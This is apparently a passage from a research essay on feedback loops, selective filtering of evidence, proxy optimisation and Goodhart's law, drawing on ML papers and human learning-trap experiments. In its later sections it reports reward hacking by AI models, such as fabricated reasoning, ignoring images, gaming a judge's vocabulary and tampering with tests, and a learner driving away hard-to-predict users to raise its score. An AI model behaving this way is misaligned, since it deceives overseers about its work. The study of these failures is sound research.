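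If the platform needs only a ranking, it can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt proved that this recovers the signal's ranking for any positive $b$, unless the starting predictions are exactly the reverse of the signal. Recovery can be slow. With the weights above, the bound on Hardt's measure of error takes about 14 rounds to halve.

Both results require the model to influence every input equally, which seems unlikely on a real platform. Suppose prominence does nothing for the good video ($b=0$) but has a large effect on the poor one ($b=3.5$), perhaps because people watch it only when it is in front of them. With a penalty of $d=3$, retraining still converges, but the predictions settle at $1/4=0.25$ for the good video and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for the poor one, so the wrong order is now permanent. A penalty of 10 would correct the order, giving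 0.09 and 0.03, but engineers would need to know that the influence varies. Hardt analyses this kind of variation and notes that the stable point may no longer be proportional to the signal.

A stable signal also reflects only the measured outcome, which here is watch time. If shocking videos hold people's attention wherever the platform displays them, shock belongs to $f^*$ as much as quality does. Retraining would then remove the errors in predicted watch time that the platform's promotion had introduced, but it would converge on a ranking that rewards shock, and the gap between watch time and satisfaction would remain.

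### Reweighting data and removing it

Promoting a video also changes how often it appears in the training data. In Hardt's model this does no harm, however large the change, because the best prediction for each video depends only on that video's own average. A video with 1,000 views counts for more in the total loss than one with 10, but neither affects the other's best prediction. (The predictive policing system ran away because it learned from the number of recorded crimes and not from crimes per visit.)

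This depends on the model being flexible enough to give each input its own prediction. Suppose people watch cooking videos for 10 minutes and sports videos for 2, but the model has to make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is 6 minutes if the two are equally common and 9.2 if 90% of the data are cooking videos. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a family of methods that includes very flexible models. The frequencies of the inputs affect what the model eventually learns if it can't represent the true relationship, but not if it can. When they do have an effect, engineers can correct for it by giving more weight to inputs that are rarer in training than in use.

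Reweighting the data cannot restore inputs that have disappeared from it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how bad this can get with a lender that sees repayments only from the people it accepts. In their example, 90% of applicants are of one type and 10% are of another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum. Raising $\theta$ increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rarer type and lowers it for the common type.

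If the lender had everyone's results, the best $\theta$ would be 0. But if $\theta$ starts slightly above 0, the lender accepts only the rarer type and sees that all of them repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the lender then estimates that the common type has a 0.7% chance of repaying. The lender's decisions in this example don't affect whether anyone repays, so the whole error comes from the rejected applicants' missing results.

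The example combines two problems. The model is too simple to predict that everybody repays, and it gets no data about the type it rejects. A model with a separate prediction for each type would not be forced into such an extreme mistake, but without data, its prediction for the rejected type could still be anything.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses what the lender still knows about rejected applicants, which is their features and a range for their chance of repaying. The model trains on real results for accepted applicants and on a pessimistic estimate of the loss for the rest. The resulting error in each round is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the average width of that range. If the lender rejects 30% of applicants and knows nothing about their chance of repaying, the product is 0.3. If it knows their chance to within a range of 20 percentage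 points, the product is 0.06. In simulated lending, the method came close to retraining with everyone's results. However, the ranges must come from a source other than the missing data, and the method may stay near the stable model without converging to it.

### Loops that stay stable and loops that don't

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their own text. If 90% of each round's data comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh, the difference between the model and the real data shrinks by 10% a round, so 35% of it remains after ten rounds. Keeping all the old data makes the correction much slower. With the same mix of new data, after many rounds, multiplying the number of rounds by ten would remove only about a fifth of the remaining error.

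This analysis assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces its data exactly, so it leaves out the sampling losses that cause model collapse. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output would not change.

Real models don't always reproduce their data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) describe a set of indistinguishable photographs of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label labels everyone a nurse, and if its labels enter the next training set, the share labeled as nurses rises. A model that randomly assigns the label "nurse" two thirds of the time mislabels more pictures but leaves the proportions unchanged.

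Taori and Hashimoto proved that if training never shifts a proportion by more than $\delta$ from its value in the data, the total shift stays below

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

where people label $m$ new examples in each round and the model labels $k$. If the model labels 80% of them, the limit is $5\delta$, however many rounds follow.

They tested this on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved because it had more data. A second task was to describe activities such as cooking in pictures where about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled people female 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds this had risen to 97%. Most of the excess over 70% came from the first round of training, before any feedback.

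The way a language model picks its words can also affect how much errors grow. When GPT-2 chose words at random according to their probabilities, leaving out the least likely ones, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Deliberately overfitting the model, so that it copied the variety of its training data more closely, lowered that final figure from 5.7 to 0.8, but this also made it much worse at predicting new text.

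A feedback loop can also raise one measure while lowering another. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated recommendations using Amazon purchase data. In the simulation, individual customers bought a wider range of products over time, but purchases across all customers became concentrated on a few popular products.

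### Scoring better by changing the inputs

In these examples the learner changes its data as a side effect, but a learner could also improve its score by changing its data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines "auto-induced distributional shift" as any change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. But a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could raise its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict, which its designers presumably don't want.

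A learner has an incentive to do this whenever it would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with plenty of capacity and training. Whether the incentive stays hidden depends on the training procedure, and they built two small tests to find out when it stays hidden.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is always 0 and 0. But if its second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If that number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and lowers the next round's loss by 1. Ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this, because the gradient reflects only the current loss.

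Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that happens to use the trick gets easier numbers and scores better, so it is more likely to be copied. Large populations often failed the test, even though the loss function was the same.

In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next round by 1. The designers want the learner to consider only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. A simple learner passed, but population-based training again often failed.

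Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, failed in 3 of 5 runs without any population, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the learner usually repeating its last move. It then mostly receives 0, the reward for cooperating twice in a row, or −0.5, the reward for defecting twice in a row, which makes cooperating look better for the current round than it is. Designing a learner to ignore the future therefore doesn't guarantee that it will.

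Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each change benefited a different learner from the one that made it, mostly prevented these failures. The next test used a simulated news service, in which seeing a topic makes readers more interested in it and readers who like what they see are more likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, and it changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers more quickly. It also caused more change at the same level of accuracy, but only when accuracy was above 60%. Moving learners between copies didn't help here.

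Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how much real readers change. They used it to compare two training procedures with the same readers and the same measure of success. In most runs, the audience ended up as a single type of reader. Knowing a reader's type then doesn't help predict clicks, because the recommender has removed the differences between readers.

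## Why can a false belief survive plentiful evidence?

People sometimes hold a false belief for years despite plenty of evidence against it. They may act in ways that keep the evidence from reaching them, like a lender that stops lending in a town it has misjudged. Or they may ignore evidence they already have. Psychologists have studied the first problem using cartoon bees, and three economists have built a theory of the second.

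### The bees that people avoid

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms despite extensive experience. In one of the paper's tasks, people saw cartoon bees one at a time and chose whether to approach or avoid each one. Approaching a friendly bee earned 1 point, approaching a dangerous one lost 3, and avoiding a bee left the score unchanged. The bees had four features with two possible values each, such as two legs or six, so there were 16 different bees. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes.

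*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes two groups of people who chose whether to approach or avoid bees. One group saw the outcome only for bees they approached, while the other also found out what the bees they avoided would have done. Fewer than 25% of the first group learned the two-feature rule for which bees to avoid, while most of the second group did. Most people in the first group relied on one relevant feature instead, for instance by avoiding every bee with six legs.

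Of the 16 bees, 12 are friendly, so someone who knows the full rule earns 12 points from them. Someone who avoids all six-legged bees earns 8, but never gets stung and has no obvious reason to doubt the rule. Avoidance even makes sense for a person who looks only at legs, because half of the six-legged bees are dangerous and approaching one earns $(1-3)/2=-1$ point on average. To learn that spotted six-legged bees are friendly, the person would have to approach some of them and look at their pattern. Avoiding the bees keeps the person from learning that pattern matters, and ignoring pattern makes avoidance seem right, much as in information self-locking.

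The trap is less common in some later experiments. *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) used bees with three features. By the end, 72% of people who saw every outcome followed the full rule, compared with 48% of those who saw outcomes only for bees they approached. Another 21% of those who saw only these outcomes followed a one-feature rule. This rose to 43% when the order of the first bees made a single feature seem to predict danger, compared with 8% of people who saw every outcome in the same order.

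Preventing the trap was harder. Liu, Newell and colleagues showed people every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one, but this did not reliably help more of them learn the full rule.

Li and colleagues had more success when they reversed the payoffs, so that people lost 1 point for approaching most bees and gained 3 for approaching those with the special combination. The odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high as with the original payoffs. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay more attention. The new payoffs may also help by changing what people see. Six-legged bees now earn $(3-1)/2=1$ point on average, so someone who looks only at legs approaches all of them and keeps losing points on the spotted ones, which is evidence against the one-feature rule.

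A trap can also make people miss later changes. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023), the combination of features that marked dangerous bees changed partway through without warning. Of the 21 people whose one-feature rule led them to avoid the affected bees, 19 kept their old rule to the end, and none reported noticing a change. Among people who had learned the full rule from the same kind of feedback, 69% noticed.

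### Narrow attention or too little exploration?

Liu, Newell and colleagues estimated attention by fitting a learning model to each person's choices, since choices don't show attention directly. Showing the bees in the order that encouraged the trap also made estimated attention more lopsided. But some people who followed neither rule attended broadly and still earned little, apparently because they struggled to learn which combinations were dangerous.

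*The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two eye-tracking experiments with 324 people. People who fell into the trap narrowed their gaze to one feature. Making some features easier to see than others changed how often the trap occurred, which is evidence that attention helps cause it.

Young children seem to have some protection. *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults* (Ohio State News, 2022) describes an experiment by Nathaniel Blanco, Brandon Turner and Vladimir Sloutsky in which 30 children aged 4 or 5 and 38 adults sorted imaginary creatures into two types. The adults quickly found the feature that always gave the right answer and looked at little else. The children learned more slowly and kept looking at all the features. Halfway through, a previously irrelevant feature began to determine the type. Everyone could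 see this feature, but the children were more likely to notice the change. People who had focused more narrowly before the switch were also more likely to miss the new feature, according to the study's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted under the same headline.

In the approach-or-avoid task, however, children's advantage may come mainly from a willingness to take risks. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) replaced the bees with patterned blocks that could earn participants 1 star or sticker or lose them 2. Only 10% of adults learned the full rule, compared with 70% of children aged 4 to 7. This comparison favors the children because Liquin and Gopnik excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. Children still did better than adults in a later study without this exclusion.

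In that study, participants also guessed whether each of the first four blocks would make them lose rewards. Children and adults made similar guesses but acted on them differently. When they expected a loss, children aged 4 or 5 tried the block about 76% of the time and adults about 6% of the time. The youngest children learned more about the rule this way but finished with fewer rewards than the adults.

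Liquin and Gopnik then chose which blocks people tried. When participants saw all four types of block, 59% of the children and 43% of the adults learned the full rule. When they saw only three types, as a typical adult would, the figures fell to 16% and 6%. So most of the difference between children and adults came from the evidence they had gathered. Attention may also matter, since many people who saw all four types didn't learn the rule.

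### Evidence that people have but don't notice

*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains how errors can persist even when people are shown every outcome. In the theory, a person has a model of the world, which is a set of possibilities with a probability for each, and she uses it to decide what to notice. If she thinks a fact can't improve her decisions, she ignores it, even if it would show that her model is wrong.

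Suppose someone often gets colds and can take a medicine that costs £2. A quick recovery is worth £10 to her. The medicine does nothing. Half of all colds clear up quickly with or without it, but she is certain that only 20% do without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of what happens when she takes it.

She learns correctly that she recovers quickly half the time with the medicine. She believes the rate without it is 20%, so the medicine seems to raise her chance by 30 percentage points, which is worth £3, and she keeps buying it. The theory assumes she could also observe what happens without the medicine, for example by watching a friend who has similar colds and never takes it. If the friend recovers quickly from 50 out of 100 colds, that result is about 5 billion times as likely under the true rate of 50% as under the 20% she believes. But she doesn't count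 her friend's recoveries because she thinks she already knows the rate.

To define when such an error can last, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues compare how well two models explain what the person has noticed:

$$\frac{P(\text{what she has noticed}\mid\text{her model})}{P(\text{what she has noticed}\mid\text{the true model})}.$$

If this ratio can fall to zero as data accumulate, she may eventually realize from what she notices that something is wrong. An error is attentionally stable if she can ignore some of the data in a way that she believes loses her nothing and that keeps the ratio from falling to zero.

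The patient's error is stable. Suppose she initially gave a 10% probability to the true recovery rate with the medicine. The probability her model gives to the outcomes she notices is then always at least 10% of the probability the true model gives them. If she also counted her friend's recoveries, this ratio would fall towards zero.

### How people find out by accident

People sometimes discover an error while trying to learn something else, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call incidental learning. Suppose the patient thinks that either 20% or 35% of colds clear up quickly without medicine, and her doctor regularly asks for her best estimate, so she now has to count. If 50 of 100 colds clear up quickly, neither of her theories fits. The data are about 110 times as likely under a rate of 50% as under 35%, and this ratio tends to grow as she counts more colds.

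Being uncertain isn't always enough for her to discover the error. If she only has to choose whether to take the medicine, she could notice which of her two rates fits the data better without noticing that both fit badly. She is more likely to notice this when a decision requires her to look at the data in detail.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues discuss a bagel seller whose records the economist Steven Levitt studied. The seller chose reasonable quantities but kept setting the wrong prices. Adding up the profits, which the seller had to do anyway, would reveal a mistake about demand at the current price. But the seller could miss a mistake about demand at a higher price by never thinking to examine it. Levitt attributed the poor pricing to limited feedback, but Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that he found the mistake using the seller's own data.

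Knowing less at the start can help someone find a mistake, which is one reason to ask an outsider for advice. Suppose a seller knows that demand is low but misjudges the best price when it is low. A consultant who shares the misjudgement but doesn't know whether demand is high or low has to study the sales figures to find out, and may then see that neither possibility matches them.

An experiment on base-rate neglect by Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel gives some support to this idea. Base-rate neglect means judging from a test result without allowing for how rare a condition is. For example, if 1% of people have a disease and a test is right 90% of the time, only about 8% of people who test positive have it. Bordalo (2025) recounts in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”* that participants who knew how common a disease was and how accurate the test was kept making this mistake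 for up to 200 rounds, despite seeing the true outcome each time. Participants who didn't know these figures formed more accurate beliefs.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that people who lacked the figures had to pay attention to the outcomes. Bordalo's explanation is that people mistake the problem for a different kind and then use the wrong method to solve it. Both explanations fit the result. If Bordalo's is right, more information may not help people who keep using the wrong method.

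### Why neglect is more stable than overcomplication

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that, in an unchanging environment, the mistaken belief that a useful predictor is irrelevant can persist whatever choices and payoffs a person faces. The opposite mistake, treating an irrelevant predictor as useful, is easier to discover.

Suppose a seaweed farmer wrongly believes that the size of cuttings doesn't affect the harvest. This farmer has no reason to compare harvests from cuttings of different sizes. Now suppose another farmer wrongly believes that the phase of the moon affects the harvest, but is unsure by how much. This farmer has to forecast each harvest for a buyer, and so compares harvests from different phases. If the harvests are all about the same, the data don't fit any of the effects the farmer thought possible.

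The second farmer's mistake can also last if the farmer is already certain of the moon's effect or never has to make a decision that depends on it. But some situations will expose this mistake, whereas no situation of the kind Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues study is certain to expose the first farmer's. They suggest this may be why people's categories are more often too broad than too fine.

A larger error can also be more stable than a smaller one. Someone who believes she never forgets to claim her travel expenses has no reason to check. If she knew that she sometimes forgets, she might put a claim on her to-do list, find it still there a year later, and realise that she forgets more often than she thought.

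A serious error can go unnoticed because people decide what to attend to based on the benefit they expect, which may be far below the true benefit. Making decisions easier can even do harm. If a firm follows a pricing program built on a false model of its customers, its managers may never look at the sales figures where they would have seen the mistake.

### The seaweed farmers

Seaweed farmers in Bali provide field evidence that people can overlook something important in their own work. The farmers cut seaweed into pieces called pods and plant them along the sea floor. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Farmer Decision-Making and Technology Experimentation in Indonesia*, people in Nusa Penida district have farmed seaweed since the 1980s, and a crop takes only 35 to 40 days. A farmer could therefore see about nine or ten harvests a year. Yet 86% of the farmers in the sample couldn't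 say what pod size they used or which size they thought best.

The trials in Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein's *Learning Through Noticing* (2014) suggested that the farmers were especially far from the best choice of pod size. J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia* gives the sample as 232 farmers. Access to the trial data alone did not lead the farmers to learn. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationships they had overlooked.

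Hanna and colleagues noted in a 2012 version of the paper that most theories of learning would explain such a failure by a lack of data. The trial data make that explanation less convincing here. But the summaries both directed the farmers' attention and saved them the work of analysing the results. Some farmers may have cared about pod size after seeing the raw data but been unable to interpret the numbers. The 86% figure is better evidence of inattention, since farmers don't need statistics to know roughly how large their own pods are.

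The remedy depends on why the evidence had no effect. In the bee experiments, people didn't see the outcomes for bees they avoided, and showing them those outcomes helped many people. The farmers had relevant data but needed someone to show them which part mattered. Many real cases probably combine the two problems, because people who neglect a feature also have little reason to experiment with it.

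### What the theory assumes

To separate inattention from missing data, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that people can observe what every option would have earned, including the ones they reject. They also assume that people can look up any past information they now consider useful, even if they ignored it at the time. The first assumption makes errors easier to discover than they often are in practice. The second can make them harder to discover, because someone who can't look things up later may take note of more at the time, and some of it may contradict her model. The second assumption also makes it less surprising that, as they prove, a complete archive of past outcomes won't expose a stable error, since a person who could already look up anything useful gains nothing from an archive.

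A further assumption also makes errors harder to discover. The theory lets people ignore everything their model treats as useless, however striking it is. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people would notice a mushroom cloud on the horizon even if they had never heard of nuclear weapons. They defend the assumption with evidence that people can overlook surprisingly obvious things. In one experiment they cite, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule, even when an eye tracker showed that they had looked straight at it. (This is also a reason for caution about using gaze to measure attention.)

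They argue that the theory only requires people to overlook patterns that build up over time, which is easier than overlooking a gorilla. The patient may notice each of her friend's quick recoveries without noticing how often they happen. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) makes a similar point about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a high result makes a low one more likely to follow. It uses attentional stability to explain why someone may not discover this mistake. Discovering it would require sorting second results by the first results, and someone who believes the false model has no reason to do that.

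The most extreme assumption is that the person assigns the truth zero probability. Bayes' rule, which the theory uses for learning, multiplies each prior probability by how well that possibility explains the evidence, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The person can't learn the truth within her model, so the theory needs a separate test for when she would abandon that model. The theory doesn't specify what she would believe after abandoning it.

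If the patient gave the truth even a tiny probability, she would eventually discover it, because the theory also assumes that she attends to anything that might prove useful. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues treat these two extremes as a simplified picture of someone for whom attending takes a little effort. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the medicine is useless. If it is, finding out would save her £2 per cold, or £200 over 100 colds, so she expects to gain at most 20 pence by checking. If she would pay more than 20 pence to avoid counting her friend's recoveries, she won't count them, and she will go on buying the medicine.

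## Is selective filtering of training signals a distinct failure mode?

A lender that avoids a town, a model that answers without looking at the picture and a patient who never counts her friend's recoveries all keep errors that further evidence could correct. In each case, the learner's current state or its score determines which signals can change the learner, so all three fit the working definition of selective filtering. But they may not share a distinct failure mode. The filtering could be a side effect of optimising a bad proxy, or it could be what statisticians already call selection bias. The distinction matters because each explanation calls for a different fix.

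This section covers only unintended filtering. Deliberate interference, such as a company hiding evidence from a regulator or a model tampering with its own tests, is a separate issue.

### What a proxy does to whatever it leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another.

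In the example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one path the system could take if no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
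|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, and get a higher score.

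Nothing in this model learns, but we can extend it to information. Surveying viewers about their satisfaction takes screen space, and representing their answers takes network capacity. If neither helps raise watch time, a system that optimises watch time will cut both to the minimum. On this view, filtering is just what happens to information that the proxy leaves out.

### When is this harmful?

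Driving some attributes to their minimum isn't always bad, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a condition, called compactness, under which it is. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They proved that, provided the neglected attributes can fall far enough, compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, optimizing it eventually causes arbitrarily large harm.

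Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose true utility is $x+y$, where $x$ is happiness and $y$ is beauty, neither can be negative, and the world must satisfy $2^x+2^y\le20$. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

The proxy lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the proxy will leave us worse off than we are now. Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. We could rescale utility to run from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness would then fail, although the proxy would still lead to the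 same bad state.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one neglected feature is above its minimum. If this holds, the proxy never leads to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than if we had done nothing.

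Neth calculates that maximising the proxy in the example yields 2.4 fewer units of utility than the best state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units to measure and maximise true utility instead. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 units if the world starts with 3 of each and gains 0.25 if it starts with 2 of each.

Actual Balance is easy to apply to information. A platform satisfies this condition if it surveys some viewers today and would serve them worse without any surveys, whatever else it did. But all these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm begins.

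### Which variant of Goodhart's law?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal. It doesn't discuss filtering, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Variant | Why the proxy and the goal separate | Closest example of filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise | A lender rejects a good town after an unlucky sample |
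| Extremal | Selection leads to conditions where the old relationship doesn't hold, or where the learner had too few observations to know it | A bird classifier relies on backgrounds and meets a duck in a field |
| Causal | Acting on the system changes the relationship | Patrols change the crime records that direct later patrols |
| Adversarial | Other agents respond to the measure with goals of their own | None, because this requires intent |

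The regressional variant is unavoidable but often mild. If a goal and its measurement error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a case that measures 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that measures 6 has an expected true value of 3. Selecting for higher measurements still raises the expected true value, but by less than the measurement rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and notes that Bayesian reasoning can correct for this kind of error.

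*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors in the measure are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Selecting more strongly for high scores then leads to worse results on the goal.

The classification supports the broadest argument for the proxy-failure view. A learner can only optimise an estimate of the reward, based on the data it has. The lender's estimate of 75% was a proxy for a true repayment rate of 85%. So even a learner with the right reward can suffer proxy failure, and every case of filtering fits somewhere in the table. But the lender can't tell from such a broad diagnosis whether to change what it optimises or make more loans.

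### Many behaviours, one score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific account for AI models, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People's goals have many dimensions, while a reward is often a single number. Compressing the goals into that number gives the same score to behaviours that people would judge very differently. For example, a sound proof and a fabricated argument earn the same reward if they end in the same answer.

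According to the hypothesis, two further processes turn this lost information into a failure. Optimisation pushes the model towards behaviour that scores well with little effort, and as the model and its evaluator repeatedly adjust to each other, their shared blind spots can become stable. Wang and colleagues include models that answer correctly without using the picture, and group them with fabricated reasoning because a correct final answer earns the same reward however the model reached it. This grouping already covers the neglected pictures and videos, so they don't need a new category.

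It is less clear how much follows from compression alone. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that if a learner can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A learner can't learn anything from a constant proxy.

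A hackable proxy doesn't guarantee that a given learner will exploit it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a single number can correctly rank the possible answers to a particular task. The failure also requires an optimiser that can find and favour the proxy's mistakes. In one of Wahi's examples, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at identifying defects didn't change.

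### The case for selection bias and poor exploration

Selection bias arises when the way cases enter a dataset is related to what people want to estimate from it. A bank's repayment records have this problem because they include only borrowers it approved. If the learner's own choices cause the bias, the usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option to learn about it.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a learner can succeed without exploring. In each round, their learner picks the option that looks best and sees only that option's reward. The rewards are correct apart from random noise, so a bad proxy can't explain any failure.

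Suppose headline A attracts 50% of a site's readers and headline B attracts 70%, but after an unlucky start the site estimates that B attracts only 30%. It therefore always shows A, and the results match its estimate of 50% for A. Slivkins and colleagues use "decoy" for a false set of estimates like this one, which is right about the option it recommends and wrong only about options the learner never tries.

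If the site knew that the two rates add up to 120%, it could infer from observing 50% for A that B attracts 70%, so the decoy would no longer be possible. Slivkins and colleagues proved that, when a learner is choosing among a finite number of possible explanations, its average loss per round shrinks to zero if and only if there are no decoys. A decoy creates some chance that the learner will choose the wrong option forever. If that chance were 10% for the headlines, the site would lose at least 2 readers in every 100 on average, however long it ran.

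The chance of getting stuck can be very small, and the proof assumes only one early observation of each option. Still, the result extends to reinforcement learning and other kinds of feedback, and Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost every instance of several standard problems. A learner does better if it meets enough different situations and can apply what it learns in one to another. This explains why Jiang and colleagues' lender failed on applicants who shared no features with anyone else.

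The selection-bias account is weaker when evidence arrives but has no effect. Unlike Slivkins and colleagues' learner, which fits all of its data, the patient ignores some of hers. In Zou and colleagues' terms, exploration improves action selection, but the learner may also be bad at belief tracking. We could describe poor belief tracking as a misspecified model or a failure of optimisation, both long familiar, but filtering would then be a collection of known problems rather than selection bias.

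### The case for a distinct failure

Ordinary proxy failure usually leaves evidence that people can use to correct it. When YouTube optimised for clicks, viewers who clicked a misleading thumbnail could still complain or close the video. If a system removes that evidence, the proxy can keep failing without anyone noticing.

The standard remedies depend on such evidence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a person can get steady improvement by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This assumes that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly, and that the person can see the current state. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything, and considers the less demanding rule of stopping when things get worse. But even this rule requires knowing whether things are getting worse, so a platform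 whose records contain no trace of regret can't use either remedy.

Filtering can also produce different data from overoptimisation. Wahi identifies overoptimisation by a proxy score that rises while the quality of the work falls. A lender that wrongly rejects a town shows no such divergence, because its profit and its service to borrowers both stay lower than they could be. More training also tends to worsen the exploitation of a proxy, but in the puzzle experiment a larger training budget let most runs escape the filtering.

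None of this settles whether selective filtering is a distinct failure mode, since a lender with the right reward but missing data is a standard case of poor exploration. Showing that filtering is distinct would require a learner that has the right reward and sees all the relevant evidence, yet still doesn't learn from it.

### When the right reward stalls learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, come close to providing one. In their simplest model, an answer's logit changes much as in Yao and colleagues' formula, at the rate

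$$\pi(y)\,[\,r(y)-V\,],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. The learner follows the exact gradient, so every possible answer counts in every update, including those it would rarely produce. There is no sampling and therefore nothing to explore.

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining answers are bad, with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.01\times1.44=0.014$, while the mediocre answer's grows at $0.3\times1.24=0.37$, about 26 times as fast. If the mediocre answer's probability rises to 99% and the best answer's falls to 0.1%, the average reward is about 0.78, and the best answer's logit grows at a rate of only 0.0002.

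So a learner can stall on a mediocre answer even when the reward is exactly right. A wrong reward can prevent this. If the mediocre answer gets a reward of −1, the average reward starts at −0.98 and only the best answer is above average, so the learner moves directly towards it.

Shang and colleagues proved that the extra delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The time needed grows at least as fast as $\pi_0^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, where $\pi_0$ is the best answer's starting probability, and no faster than $\pi_0^{-1}$ with the altered reward. The guarantee is weaker in relative terms, because making the best answer 100 times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio of the two times by a factor of only about 1.4.

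They use this analysis to classify reward errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
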